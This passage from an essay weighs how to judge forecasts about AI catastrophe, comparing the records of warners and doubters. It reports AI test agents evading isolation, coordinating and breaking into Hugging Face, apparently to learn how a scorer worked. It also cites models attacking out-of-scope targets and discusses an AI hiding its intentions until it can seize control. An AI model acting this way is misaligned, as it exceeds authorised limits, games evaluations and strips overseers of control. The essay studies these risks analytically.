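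The scores may instead reflect people's tendency to overestimate how much others share their views. Someone whose own estimate is 32 percent will tend to guess too high for everyone else and score badly, whether or not 32 percent is right. Karger, Rosenberg and their co-authors found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. Someone whose own estimate is one in a million can err in the other direction, but this barely affects their score, because they cannot guess more than one percentage point below a median of 1 percent.

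Another problem, Hadshar notes, is that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, with whom many of them had discussed forecasts for years. They were no better than experts at predicting experts. On AI, the best-scoring fifth of the experts was five people.

The method fails when all the forecasters share an error. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 10 percent, but every forecaster says 1 percent because they all rely on the same mistaken report. If one of them spots the mistake, she still gets a perfect score by predicting that the other team will say 1 percent. If she predicts 10 percent, she is penalized, although she is the only one who is right. The scores would be the same if the true chance were one in a million. A forecaster with private knowledge has the same incentive as a player in Lehmann's example, who is shown a photograph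 of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognizes the species but earns money only for matching other players' labels does better to write "lynx".

### Signs on the way to a disaster

Warners and reassurers can also look for events that they disagree about and that would happen before the disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

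A *conditional tree* organizes such a search. Forecasters start with the disaster *D* and pick an earlier event *E* that seems to matter. They estimate the chance of *E*, then the chance of *D* if *E* happens and if it doesn't, and they can add later events to each branch. The estimates must fit together:

$$P(D) = P(E)\,P(D \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(D \mid \text{not } E)$$

One question in the 22-person project was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The skeptics gave this a chance of about 1 percent and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent. By the formula, their estimate should fall to 0.09 percent if it does not happen. The skeptics therefore think the answer will very probably leave their estimate almost unchanged.

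A warner might give the same event a 30 percent chance. If it happens, the result favors her over the skeptics by 30 to 1, and if it doesn't, the result favors the skeptics by 1.4 to 1. A few questions like that would show which side forecasts better much sooner than waiting for the disaster would.

Trees can also show that a forecaster's beliefs are inconsistent. Molly Hickman, who helped to run the tournament and later worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, imagines a skeptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at about one in a million. He gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says that if it happened, he would raise his estimate to one in a thousand. But 1 percent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is ten times his estimate of the total risk, so he has to change at least one of his numbers.

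The weakness is that nobody can score the last step, the chance of disaster once *E* has happened. A warner who correctly predicts the cyberattack deserves credit for her view of cyberattacks. She deserves credit for her view of extinction only to the extent that the two are connected, and that connection may be what the two sides dispute. In the 22-person project, participants expected even their best question to narrow a gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The skeptics put the chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, at 30 percent over the next thousand years, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. Much of the disagreement was about timing, and questions due by 2030 can test only a small part of that.

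### Near misses

Engineers have long used a related method for nuclear reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews incidents at power plants for *accident precursors*, events that could have damaged a reactor core if more had gone wrong. For each one, analysts estimate the chance that it would have led to core damage. If a hundred incidents each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the expected number of core-damage accidents is 0.1, even if no core was damaged.

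In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misread the state of the reactor. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered. In 1979 a stuck valve and the same misreading led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Anyone counting only meltdowns would have overlooked Davis-Besse, even though the same failures had occurred there.

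Counting near misses can greatly speed up the comparison between warner and reassurer. Suppose the forecasters from earlier, who put the chance of disaster at 2 percent and 0.1 percent a year, agree that one dangerous incident in ten becomes a disaster. The warner must then expect an incident in 20 percent of years and the reassurer in 1 percent. About 14 years without an incident would favor the reassurer by 20 to 1, compared with 156 years if they counted only disasters. A single year with an incident would favor the warner by 20 to 1, even if the incident caused no harm.

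This all depends on the agreed figure of one in ten. For a reactor, engineers can study how often each pump and valve fails. For nuclear war, there are only episodes such as the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Someone who predicts catastrophe sees a war that one man's judgment averted, while someone who predicts safety sees a system in which people check the computers, and doubts that Petrov's superiors would have launched over five reported missiles.

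Suppose historians agree on a list of ten such episodes. If each had a 10 percent chance of starting a war, there was a 65 percent chance of at least one war. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, that chance was 1 percent. The absence of a war favors the lower figure by only 2.8 to 1. The list also depends on who keeps it, because a government that investigates and publishes its errors will seem to have more close calls than one that hides them.

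### A bet on the end of the world

If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to collect on an ordinary bet, but the person predicting extinction can take the money in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning about AI. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

If Yudkowsky cares equally about a dollar in 2017 and a dollar of the same purchasing power in 2030, he gains on average when $100 is more than $200 multiplied by the chance that the world survives. That is true when the chance that the world ends is above 50 percent. Under that assumption, his taking the bet suggests that he thought the chance was higher than that.

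But the bet is also a loan. A debt that doubles in thirteen years carries an interest rate of about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. Somebody who prefers money now to money later will accept the bet at a lower probability of doom. If he discounts the future at a rate *r*, his break-even probability is

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{(1+r)^{13}}{2}$$

| Discount rate above inflation | Break-even chance that the world ends |
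|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

So the bet alone fits a wide range of beliefs. It is odder still if Yudkowsky could borrow cheaply elsewhere. A bank that lent him $100 at 2 percent above inflation would ask for about $129 in 2030 and, like Caplan, couldn't collect if the world ended. Anyone able to borrow on such terms should prefer the bank, whatever he thinks of AI. Caplan's side of the bet reveals just as little about his beliefs. If he would otherwise have saved the $100, the end of the world would make those savings worthless too. The bet is better for him than a savings account if it pays more interest and Yudkowsky keeps his word.

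Suppose Caplan thinks there is a 2 percent chance each year that Yudkowsky becomes unable or unwilling to pay. The expected repayment then falls from $200 to about $154, a return of 3.4 percent a year. A 2 percent yearly risk of doom would lower Caplan's return by the same amount, so readers cannot tell from the bet's price which risk it reflects. Someone who warns of doom could offer property as security, but people with property can usually borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

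Moderate warners can hardly bet at all. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance of the end by 2030, and doesn't discount the future, should promise to repay at most about $105 in 2030 for $100 today. That is 0.4 percent interest a year, which few lenders would accept. These bets mostly suit people with extreme views, so a public list of them would make warners in general look more extreme than they are. And if Caplan collects in 2030, the evidence will favor a reassurer over a warner by only 2 to 1 if the reassurer was certain the world would survive and the warner gave it even odds.

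### Measuring skill at forecasting extinction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that none of these substitutes can show who is good at forecasting extinction from AI. If someone who has called many elections correctly announced that aliens will land within a year, her election record would be no reason to believe her, because the events are too different. Narayanan and Kapoor say extinction from AI is just as different from anything forecasters have a record on. They also say reciprocal scoring doesn't help, since forecasters with little evidence will tend to copy the medians the tournament has already published.

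Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating tiny risks. They consider two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. They calculate that if events of all probabilities were equally common, it would take on the order of a hundred million questions before the better forecaster was 95 percent likely to lead on the log score, and a trillion on the Brier score.

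The figure of a hundred million questions assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference in their scores is luck in which questions each got. If they answer the same questions, they agree on 99 out of 100, the luck cancels, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. If the questions cover only events whose true chance is below 1 percent, roughly a thousand are enough. A forecaster who says 1 percent when the truth is one in a million is even easier to catch. About 300 comparable cases in which nothing happened would count against her by 20 to 1, according to the rule for how slowly years without a catastrophe reveal exaggeration.

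Forecasters could build a record of several hundred rare events for earthquakes or floods. For AI, it is hard to find even a dozen cases that resemble extinction, so the objection to high estimates rests mainly on the argument from elections and aliens. That argument is good, but it applies equally to low estimates. A superforecaster who says 0.38 percent has no more of a record on extinctions than an expert who says 3 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor set underestimates aside because, they say, people who want to restrict AI must justify their numbers. That is a reasonable principle for deciding who owes the public an explanation, but it gives no reason to think the true risk is low.

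Hickman replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, only in vaguer language, when they call a risk "negligible" or "not urgent." She thinks the exact figures for extinction matter less than identifying the warning signs and tracking how estimates change. She also argues that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they call AI all hype. Her best example of forecasting an unusual event is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. On Metaculus, the estimated chance of an invasion before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, while some published articles were still saying it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example is impressive, but she chose it knowing the outcome, and forecasters got their answer within weeks, which they can't do for extinction.

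The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is measurable, and that people who have shown it will probably predict later milestones well. The two sides still dispute whether that skill carries over to dangers that are both distant and improbable. Researchers have little data on forecasts made decades ahead, and accuracy on Metaculus tends to fall as the time to resolution grows. The tournament results showed no connection between short-range accuracy and beliefs about extinction. One reader of the results pointed to Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, which both have strong records and put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. He admitted that this is a tiny sample and that he had noticed it partly because he agreed with them.

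More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave that a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent. A yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, and a no would favor the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1.

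## The records of people who warn of AI catastrophe and people who doubt it

The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, but people have been making public predictions about advanced AI for more than 25 years, and events have already settled some of them. The predictions are of three kinds. Some concern what AI systems will be able to do and when. Others concern behavior and limited harm, such as whether AI agents will break into computers unasked or help an amateur make a weapon. The rest concern catastrophe, which has not happened so far.

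Both sides have made many mistakes. It helps to consider only predictions that a named person or organization made public at a known date and that events have since tested. This excludes stories about what "the safety people" or "the skeptics" used to believe. The remaining examples are not a random sample, so they show what kinds of mistakes each side makes but not how often.

### What AI systems would be able to do

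Doubters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it achieved. In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, the economist who had bet Yudkowsky that the world would survive, also bet that no AI would earn A's on five out of six of his exams by early 2029. Two months after the bet, GPT-4 earned an A on one of them. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was also substantially underestimating progress.

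People who warn of AI catastrophe have mostly expected technology to advance faster than it has. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, collected the best-known examples. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Neither technology arrived by those dates.

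In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it in 2026, they found that progress had been slower than the scenario described. This error was much smaller than those in Yudkowsky's early predictions.

A forecast that is too early is shown wrong once its date passes, but one that is too late can't be shown wrong until the event happens. A critic who checks at the end of 2027 may therefore record a failure for a scenario that expected a milestone that year and none for someone who expected it in 2050. If the milestone arrives in 2030, the scenario will have been three years early and the other forecast twenty years late.

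Yudkowsky's later record on AI capability is better, and a list of his errors from before 2010 would leave it out. In 2021 he gave AI at least a 16 percent chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, while Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, gave it 8 percent. AI did win gold by then, which favors Yudkowsky over Christiano by at least 2 to 1 and over the superforecasters by about 7 to 1.

The doubters also had a success in a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with little computing power finding a few deep insights and producing an AI that could rewrite itself. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content" (roughly, data). Modern systems depend on huge amounts of both, so Garfinkel judges that Hanson's side has held up better. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project that tried to give a computer common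 sense by having people write down its knowledge by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end.

### What AI systems would do, and what harm would follow

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

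The UK AI Security Institute found similar behavior in simulation, according to The Next Web (September 2026), when it tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 percent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent.

Some people who worried about AI had described such behavior years earlier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warned of *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. METR judged that the Hugging Face attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked, which is at least close to reward hacking. The attack is weaker evidence for the fear that AI systems will try to seize power. The 2016 paper gave no probability or date, so it gets less credit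 than a forecast that could have been proved wrong.

Suppose a warner had given such an incident a 60 percent chance of happening by the end of 2026, and a skeptic had given it 20 percent. The incident favors the warner by 3 to 1. If it had not happened, the result would have favored the skeptic by 80 percent to 40, or 2 to 1. A warner who counts the break-in as evidence for her view must also accept that several calm years would have been evidence against it. Some warners also say that a dangerous AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, which makes calm years less informative. That view is coherent, but the more weight they put on it, the less they can claim that open misbehavior by AI agents supports them.

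The incidents do not settle the 22 forecasters' question about models that can copy themselves and evade being switched off, because breaking into a company during a test shows only part of that ability. The skeptical group had put the chance of such models at about 1 percent, which now looks low.

The doubters have the better record on harm to the public. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in which novices worked in a biology laboratory with or without help from language models, and found no significant benefit from the models. This is evidence against claims that chatbots had already made amateurs dangerous. But it doesn't show that the benefit was zero, and because the trial used models from mid-2025, it is weak evidence about later ones.

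AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that AI could substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, cites those statements as a reason for caution in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Such statements may justify a precaution, but they deserve no credit as forecasts because they are compatible with any trial result.

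Many people feared that deepfakes, fabricated recordings of real people, would swing elections in 2024. There was no clear case of this, so the fear looks exaggerated. Most of these people gave no probability and named no election, so it is hard to say who was wrong and by how much.

Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) makes a testable forecast about harm from *open-weights* models, which anyone can download, retrain and run. He expects criminals to use them for hacking, causing "some number of billions of dollars in damage", after which governments will panic and ban the models. He thinks AI-assisted bioterrorism will also start small. The median number of deaths in the attacks on Wikipedia's list of non-state bioterrorism is zero, and he expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. He concedes that attacks are so rare,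 and AI progress so fast, that none might occur between those two stages. He sets no deadline, so critics can't yet say when his forecast would have failed.

| Side | Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | Yudkowsky, 1999 | World-destroying nanotechnology by 2010 | Miss |
| Warner | Yudkowsky, 2001 | His team's AI surpasses humans by 2020 | Miss |
| Warner | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | AI systems will exploit flaws in how people score them | Hit, but with no probability or date |
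| Warner | Yudkowsky, 2021 | At least 16% for Olympiad gold by 2025 | It happened, and he was closer than most |
| Warner | Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | The pace of *AI 2027* | Miss so far, because progress was slower |
| Doubter | Hanson, 2008 | Computing power and data matter more than Yudkowsky thinks | Hit |
| Doubter | Hanson, 2008 | Cyc is a promising approach | Miss |
| Doubter | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% for Olympiad gold by July 2025 | It happened, so a bad score |
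| Doubter | Caplan, 2023 | No AI can earn A's on five of his six exams by early 2029 | Probable miss |

### Did warners fear every size of training run?

A common complaint about people who warn of AI catastrophe is that they have repeatedly been wrong about the danger of large *training runs*, the long computations that produce AI models. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* reports this complaint without naming anyone who made it. According to the complaint, safety advocates feared that models trained with 10²³ operations, or individual steps of arithmetic, might be unsafe, and were wrong. They then feared 10²⁴, were wrong again, and now fear 10²⁵.

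In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, suggested to a government agency that regulation should cover "powerful AI systems", and gave 10²³ operations as an example cutoff, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed tiers of rules for the European Union, with a middle tier that started at the same figure. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, later put its "high risk" line at 3 × 10²⁴. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti co-wrote, would have banned systems above 10²⁴ and regulated those above 10²¹.

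Governments chose higher numbers. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, describes the European and American thresholds as triggers for intensive testing. SB 1047, the California bill Alexander was defending, used 10²⁶ operations together with a training cost above $100 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). Alexander's essay mistakenly gives the figure as 10²⁵, a tenth of the actual number.

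| Proposal | Operations | What it would do above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 10²³, as an example | Regulate as a "powerful AI system" |
| The Future Society | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Impose middle-tier duties |
| Miotti's treaty draft | 10²¹ and 10²⁴ | Regulate, then ban |
| Center for AI Policy | 3 × 10²⁴ | Treat as high risk, with no open release |
| European Union | 10²⁵ | Require intensive testing |
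| SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and over $100 million | Require safety plans and risk assessments |
| MIRI | 10²² and 10²⁴ | Monitor, then ban |

Different groups set different thresholds for different purposes, several of them within a year or so of each other, so no single group kept raising its threshold after each false alarm. MIRI's proposed ban, one of the most recent, starts at a size that frontier models had already far exceeded.

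People can support a compute threshold without predicting that every model above it is dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using the size of a training run as an initial filter because regulators can measure it early and outsiders can verify it, but calls it an imperfect proxy for risk. The California committee described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, said in Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* that he could give reasonable assurance that no public model, including GPT-4, had hazardous capabilities. In *NAIAC Public Comment*, Larsen (2023) wrote for the Center for AI Policy about the time remaining before AI systems develop extremely dangerous capabilities. MIRI says today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the sense it cares about.

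MIRI proposes a ban anyway because nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence. It compares the situation to driving in fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, when the driver should brake. Developers can count operations before training a model, but they learn what it can do only afterward, which may be too late. MIRI admits that a limit set too low would forgo a huge amount of value.

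The critics have a point about some of these proposals. A rule at 10²³ would have made it practically impossible to release Llama 2, which Meta published in 2023 and many people have since used and studied. Some people also described models of about that size as dangerous in themselves. One critic reports that Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a nonprofit that demonstrates AI risks, wanted the government to stop the release and thought Llama 2 more likely to cause over a billion dollars of damage than under a million. If the report is accurate, his prediction was probably wrong, since no damage on that scale has come to light. People outside AI safety groups worried too. After Llama 2's predecessor leaked, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, from Senator Hawley's office, announced a letter in which the two US senators warned of misuse and complained of "seemingly minimal" protections.

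A finding that runs of 10²³ operations were safe also applies only to the methods people used at the time. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²³ operations three years later would achieve about as much as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations at the start.

Alexander answers the complaint with the example of a doctor who warns about each larger dose of a drug. How well the comparison works depends on what the listener already believes about the danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that training runs become catastrophic at some size, and that if they do, the danger is equally likely to begin at any of ten sizes, each ten times the last, starting with 10²³.

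| Increases passed without catastrophe | Chance that some later increase is catastrophic | Chance that the next one is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 41% | 5.9% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 0% | None left to test |

Three safe increases make her slightly less worried overall and slightly more worried about the next step. After ten, she should drop the theory, so the doctor's defense eventually stops working.

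If she is instead certain that a catastrophic size exists, safe steps never reassure her. After three of them, the chance that the next one is catastrophic rises from 10 percent to 14 percent. Alexander comes close to assuming this certainty when he says it would be surprising if AI still could not hack important systems or help terrorists in 2500. His claim is reasonable for hacking, which AI systems can already do. But a skeptic can accept that AI will eventually be capable of serious damage and still doubt that it will ever cause a catastrophe, so the drug comparison assumes part of what the two sides dispute.

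### What the quiet years since 2023 show

Public alarm about AI rose sharply in 2023, and nearly four years have passed without a catastrophe. The table shows how much this counts against published estimates, calculated by applying the rule for growing dangers to the share of each warner's total probability that falls before October 2026. None of the estimates below came with a yearly breakdown, so the table uses two. One spreads the warner's risk evenly from the start of 2023 to 2100, and the other, which is harsher on the warner, puts all of it in the years to 2040. Both spread the doubter's risk evenly to 2100 and assume that the listener starts out finding the two sides equally credible.

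| Warner's estimate | Doubter's estimate | Warner's credibility now, risk spread to 2100 | Warner's credibility now, all risk by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts: 3% for extinction from AI | Superforecasters: 0.38% | 49.97% | 49.8% |
| Concerned group: 20% for existential catastrophe from AI | Skeptical group: 0.12% | 49.7% | 48.8% |

A listener who began at 50 percent should barely change that estimate in any of the four cases. Even with its entire 20 percent concentrated in 18 years, the concerned group expected less than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by now. People who warn of catastrophe and think the danger will rise as AI improves expected an even lower chance.

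Someone who made an extreme and early forecast has lost more credibility. If Yudkowsky's 2017 bet meant that he saw a 50 percent chance of the end by 2030, with the same risk each year, he gave humanity a 59 percent chance of reaching October 2026. If we first gave equal credibility to him and to someone certain of survival, his would have fallen from 50 to 37 percent by then. If he thought the risk doubled every year, it would have fallen only to 48 percent, because nearly nine tenths of the danger would still lie ahead. We cannot tell from the bet which he had in mind, or whether he thought the chance was 50 percent at all.

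Nothing in these quiet years confirms the warners' predictions of catastrophe either. Agents broke into a company in 2026, and AI systems won at mathematics. Both results bear on steps that might lead to a catastrophe, but neither is a partial catastrophe. A warner who says that events since 2023 have proved her right is treating the success of a different forecast as proof of her forecast of extinction.

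### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Most people cannot check the technical arguments about AI, so they decide partly by whom they trust. By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel wanted readers to give that estimate no more weight than one from any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel agreed that the risk deserved serious attention. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

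Garfinkel's post lists six examples. The clearest are Yudkowsky's failed forecasts of 1999 and 2001, followed by his 2008 debate with Hanson. When Hanson pressed him about the size of the jump he expected, Yudkowsky would not rule out that economic output might grow by many factors of ten in a short time once an AI had mastered nanotechnology. Garfinkel thought this claim needed much stronger arguments than Yudkowsky gave. Two more examples concern how much confidence Yudkowsky placed in his arguments. He recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50 percent in the early 2010s, when, Garfinkel says, the case still had large gaps. It depended heavily on a sudden leap in AI ability that many researchers have since come to doubt. Later he relied on mathematical results about rational choice that critics think imply little about real AI systems. Finally, Garfinkel complains that Yudkowsky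 had not publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Garfinkel calls the examples "cherry-picked" and says a complete survey would look better for Yudkowsky. In his reflections after the discussion, he explains that he set out to claim that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and picked the examples that came to mind. He dropped the claim that they were representative when he realized he couldn't defend it. He also says he should have either argued more fully for his conclusion about deference or left it out, and that he might remove the example about rational choice.

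This is selection on the outcome, as the author admits. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes twenty predictions with 90 percent confidence will get two wrong on average, and a critic could list only those two. Two misses out of three would be much stronger evidence against the forecaster. Yudkowsky made many predictions but built his working life around only a few, including the 1999 and 2001 forecasts. Garfinkel rejects the comparison of these forecasts to a bad high-school essay, because few people in their early twenties start an organization to prevent a disaster they expect within a decade. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast also closely resembles his current one about AI, so it is relevant evidence even though he was young when he made it and later disowned everything he had written before 2003.

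The researcher Richard Ngo raised a different objection in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He thinks that a mixed record comes with having new ideas in a new field, and that most people without a mixed record have never made a big claim. Judging people by their errors favors those who say little or repeat the average opinion of others. Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky is overconfident. After correcting for that, he would still give Yudkowsky's views a lot of weight, because Yudkowsky identified the important arguments before nearly anyone else.

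Garfinkel replies that being first is poor evidence of being accurate. The first person to take the Covid lab-leak theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. People can be early because they are overconfident, and they may become attached to their theories. Someone who first dismissed a theory and then changed their mind has at least shown that they respond to evidence.

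Ngo also doubted that exact probabilities matter for many decisions. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, disagreed, using the example of preventing engineered pandemics. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would do the same matters in only one world in 10,000, but if the chance is under 50 percent, it matters in more than half. Ngo answered with the example of a grant to an organization whose value depends on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims. He supposed that Yudkowsky gives those claims a 90 percent chance of being true and that he gives them 10 percent. He halved Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence and gave it 30 percent of the weight, for a combined estimate of 20.5 percent. That is only about twice Ngo's own figure, and estimates of what a grant will achieve are often uncertain by more than a factor of two.

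Ngo's approach suits a researcher choosing which ideas to explore. But someone deciding how to divide money between dangers, or how frightened to be, needs to know how likely catastrophe is, and Garfinkel's examples are relevant to that. They should reduce trust in Yudkowsky's near-certainty but not in his arguments, which people can examine separately. They also shouldn't lead anyone to conclude that AI is safe, which Garfinkel does not believe.

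Critics seldom apply this test to doubters. Garfinkel's post is about Yudkowsky, and he mentions Hanson's praise of Cyc only in a footnote. In another, he writes that Yudkowsky's views in the 2008 debate were in some respects more reasonable than Hanson's. If two failed forecasts about technology are a reason to discount Yudkowsky on extinction, then the 2.3 percent chance that superforecasters gave AI of winning Olympiad gold is a reason to discount the 0.38 percent chance they gave extinction. The Olympiad forecast is recent and about AI, and it can't be excused by youth. Like Yudkowsky's misses, it is one part of a longer record, and the superforecasters have done well on many other questions.

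The test is harder to apply to someone who has only ever said that fears about AI are silly. Like a warner who says "soon", they have given no dates for a critic to check. The lack of a list of their mistakes is no reason to trust them, because their claims are too vague to produce one.

People who warn of catastrophe can correct their own records too. In 2016 Alexander was among those who objected to OpenAI's original plan to share its work openly. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* he explains that they had pictured AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who obtained one could keep improving it. They had not foreseen how much computing power AI would need, and he is now neutral about open models. Readers can learn from such an admission which part of the old argument failed, which is more useful than a count of errors.

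### How far a record on AI carries over to catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe depends on several earlier steps, and the capability and behavior records test only some of them. Suppose a warner and a doubter each split their estimate into three parts, as follows.

| Step | Warner | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people at most mental work this century | 90% | 50% |
| If so, some systems act dangerously against their developers' wishes | 50% | 10% |
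| If so, nobody stops them before a catastrophe | 20% | 2% |
| All three | 9% | 0.1% |

If the first two steps come true, the doubter's estimate should rise from 0.1 to 2 percent, and the warner's from 9 to 20 percent. The doubter's estimate rises by a far larger factor because he had thought both steps unlikely. The gap between them shrinks from ninetyfold to tenfold. The remaining gap comes entirely from their disagreement about the last step, so the outcome of the first two steps cannot close it.

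If AI progress stalled for the rest of the century, the warner's and the doubter's estimates of the chance of catastrophe would both fall to almost nothing, whichever of them had been right about whether people can stop a dangerous system. Both sides should therefore care about the record of forecasts about AI capabilities, and warners whose timetables keep slipping should lower their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by any fixed date.

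Using a person's record on one question to judge their predictions on another is harder to justify, given Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts and the lack of a link in the persuasion tournament between short-range accuracy and views about extinction. Yudkowsky's success against the superforecasters on the Olympiad is a reason to give more weight to his view of how fast AI improves, but a much weaker reason to trust his view of whether people could control it.

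People can read the little evidence about the last step either way. The Hugging Face attack ended without a catastrophe, and OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had traced the attack to them. People who doubt catastrophe can say that this is how society handles dangerous technology, by noticing trouble and correcting it. People who warn of catastrophe can point out that Hugging Face reported the break-in four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were probably responsible, and that the agents were trying to learn how a test was scored, not to avoid being switched off.

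Alexander argues that small incidents may be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. He thinks governments do little about a coming disaster and then react strongly to the first damage. That should be enough to handle crime with open-weights models, because the early attacks will be small and survivable. It would not be enough against a superintelligent AI that wanted to take over, since it would avoid alarming anyone until it could win. If he is right, people's success in spotting and correcting clumsy attempts will be weak evidence that they could stop a competent one.

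That argument protects the warning from most of the evidence that could count against it, so doubters have reason to be suspicious of it. It would be more convincing if warners said in advance what they expect to see in the years before such a takeover, for example that newer models will more often behave well only when they can tell they are being tested. Evaluators could check for that at regular intervals and publish the results, and the last step would then begin to have a record of its own.
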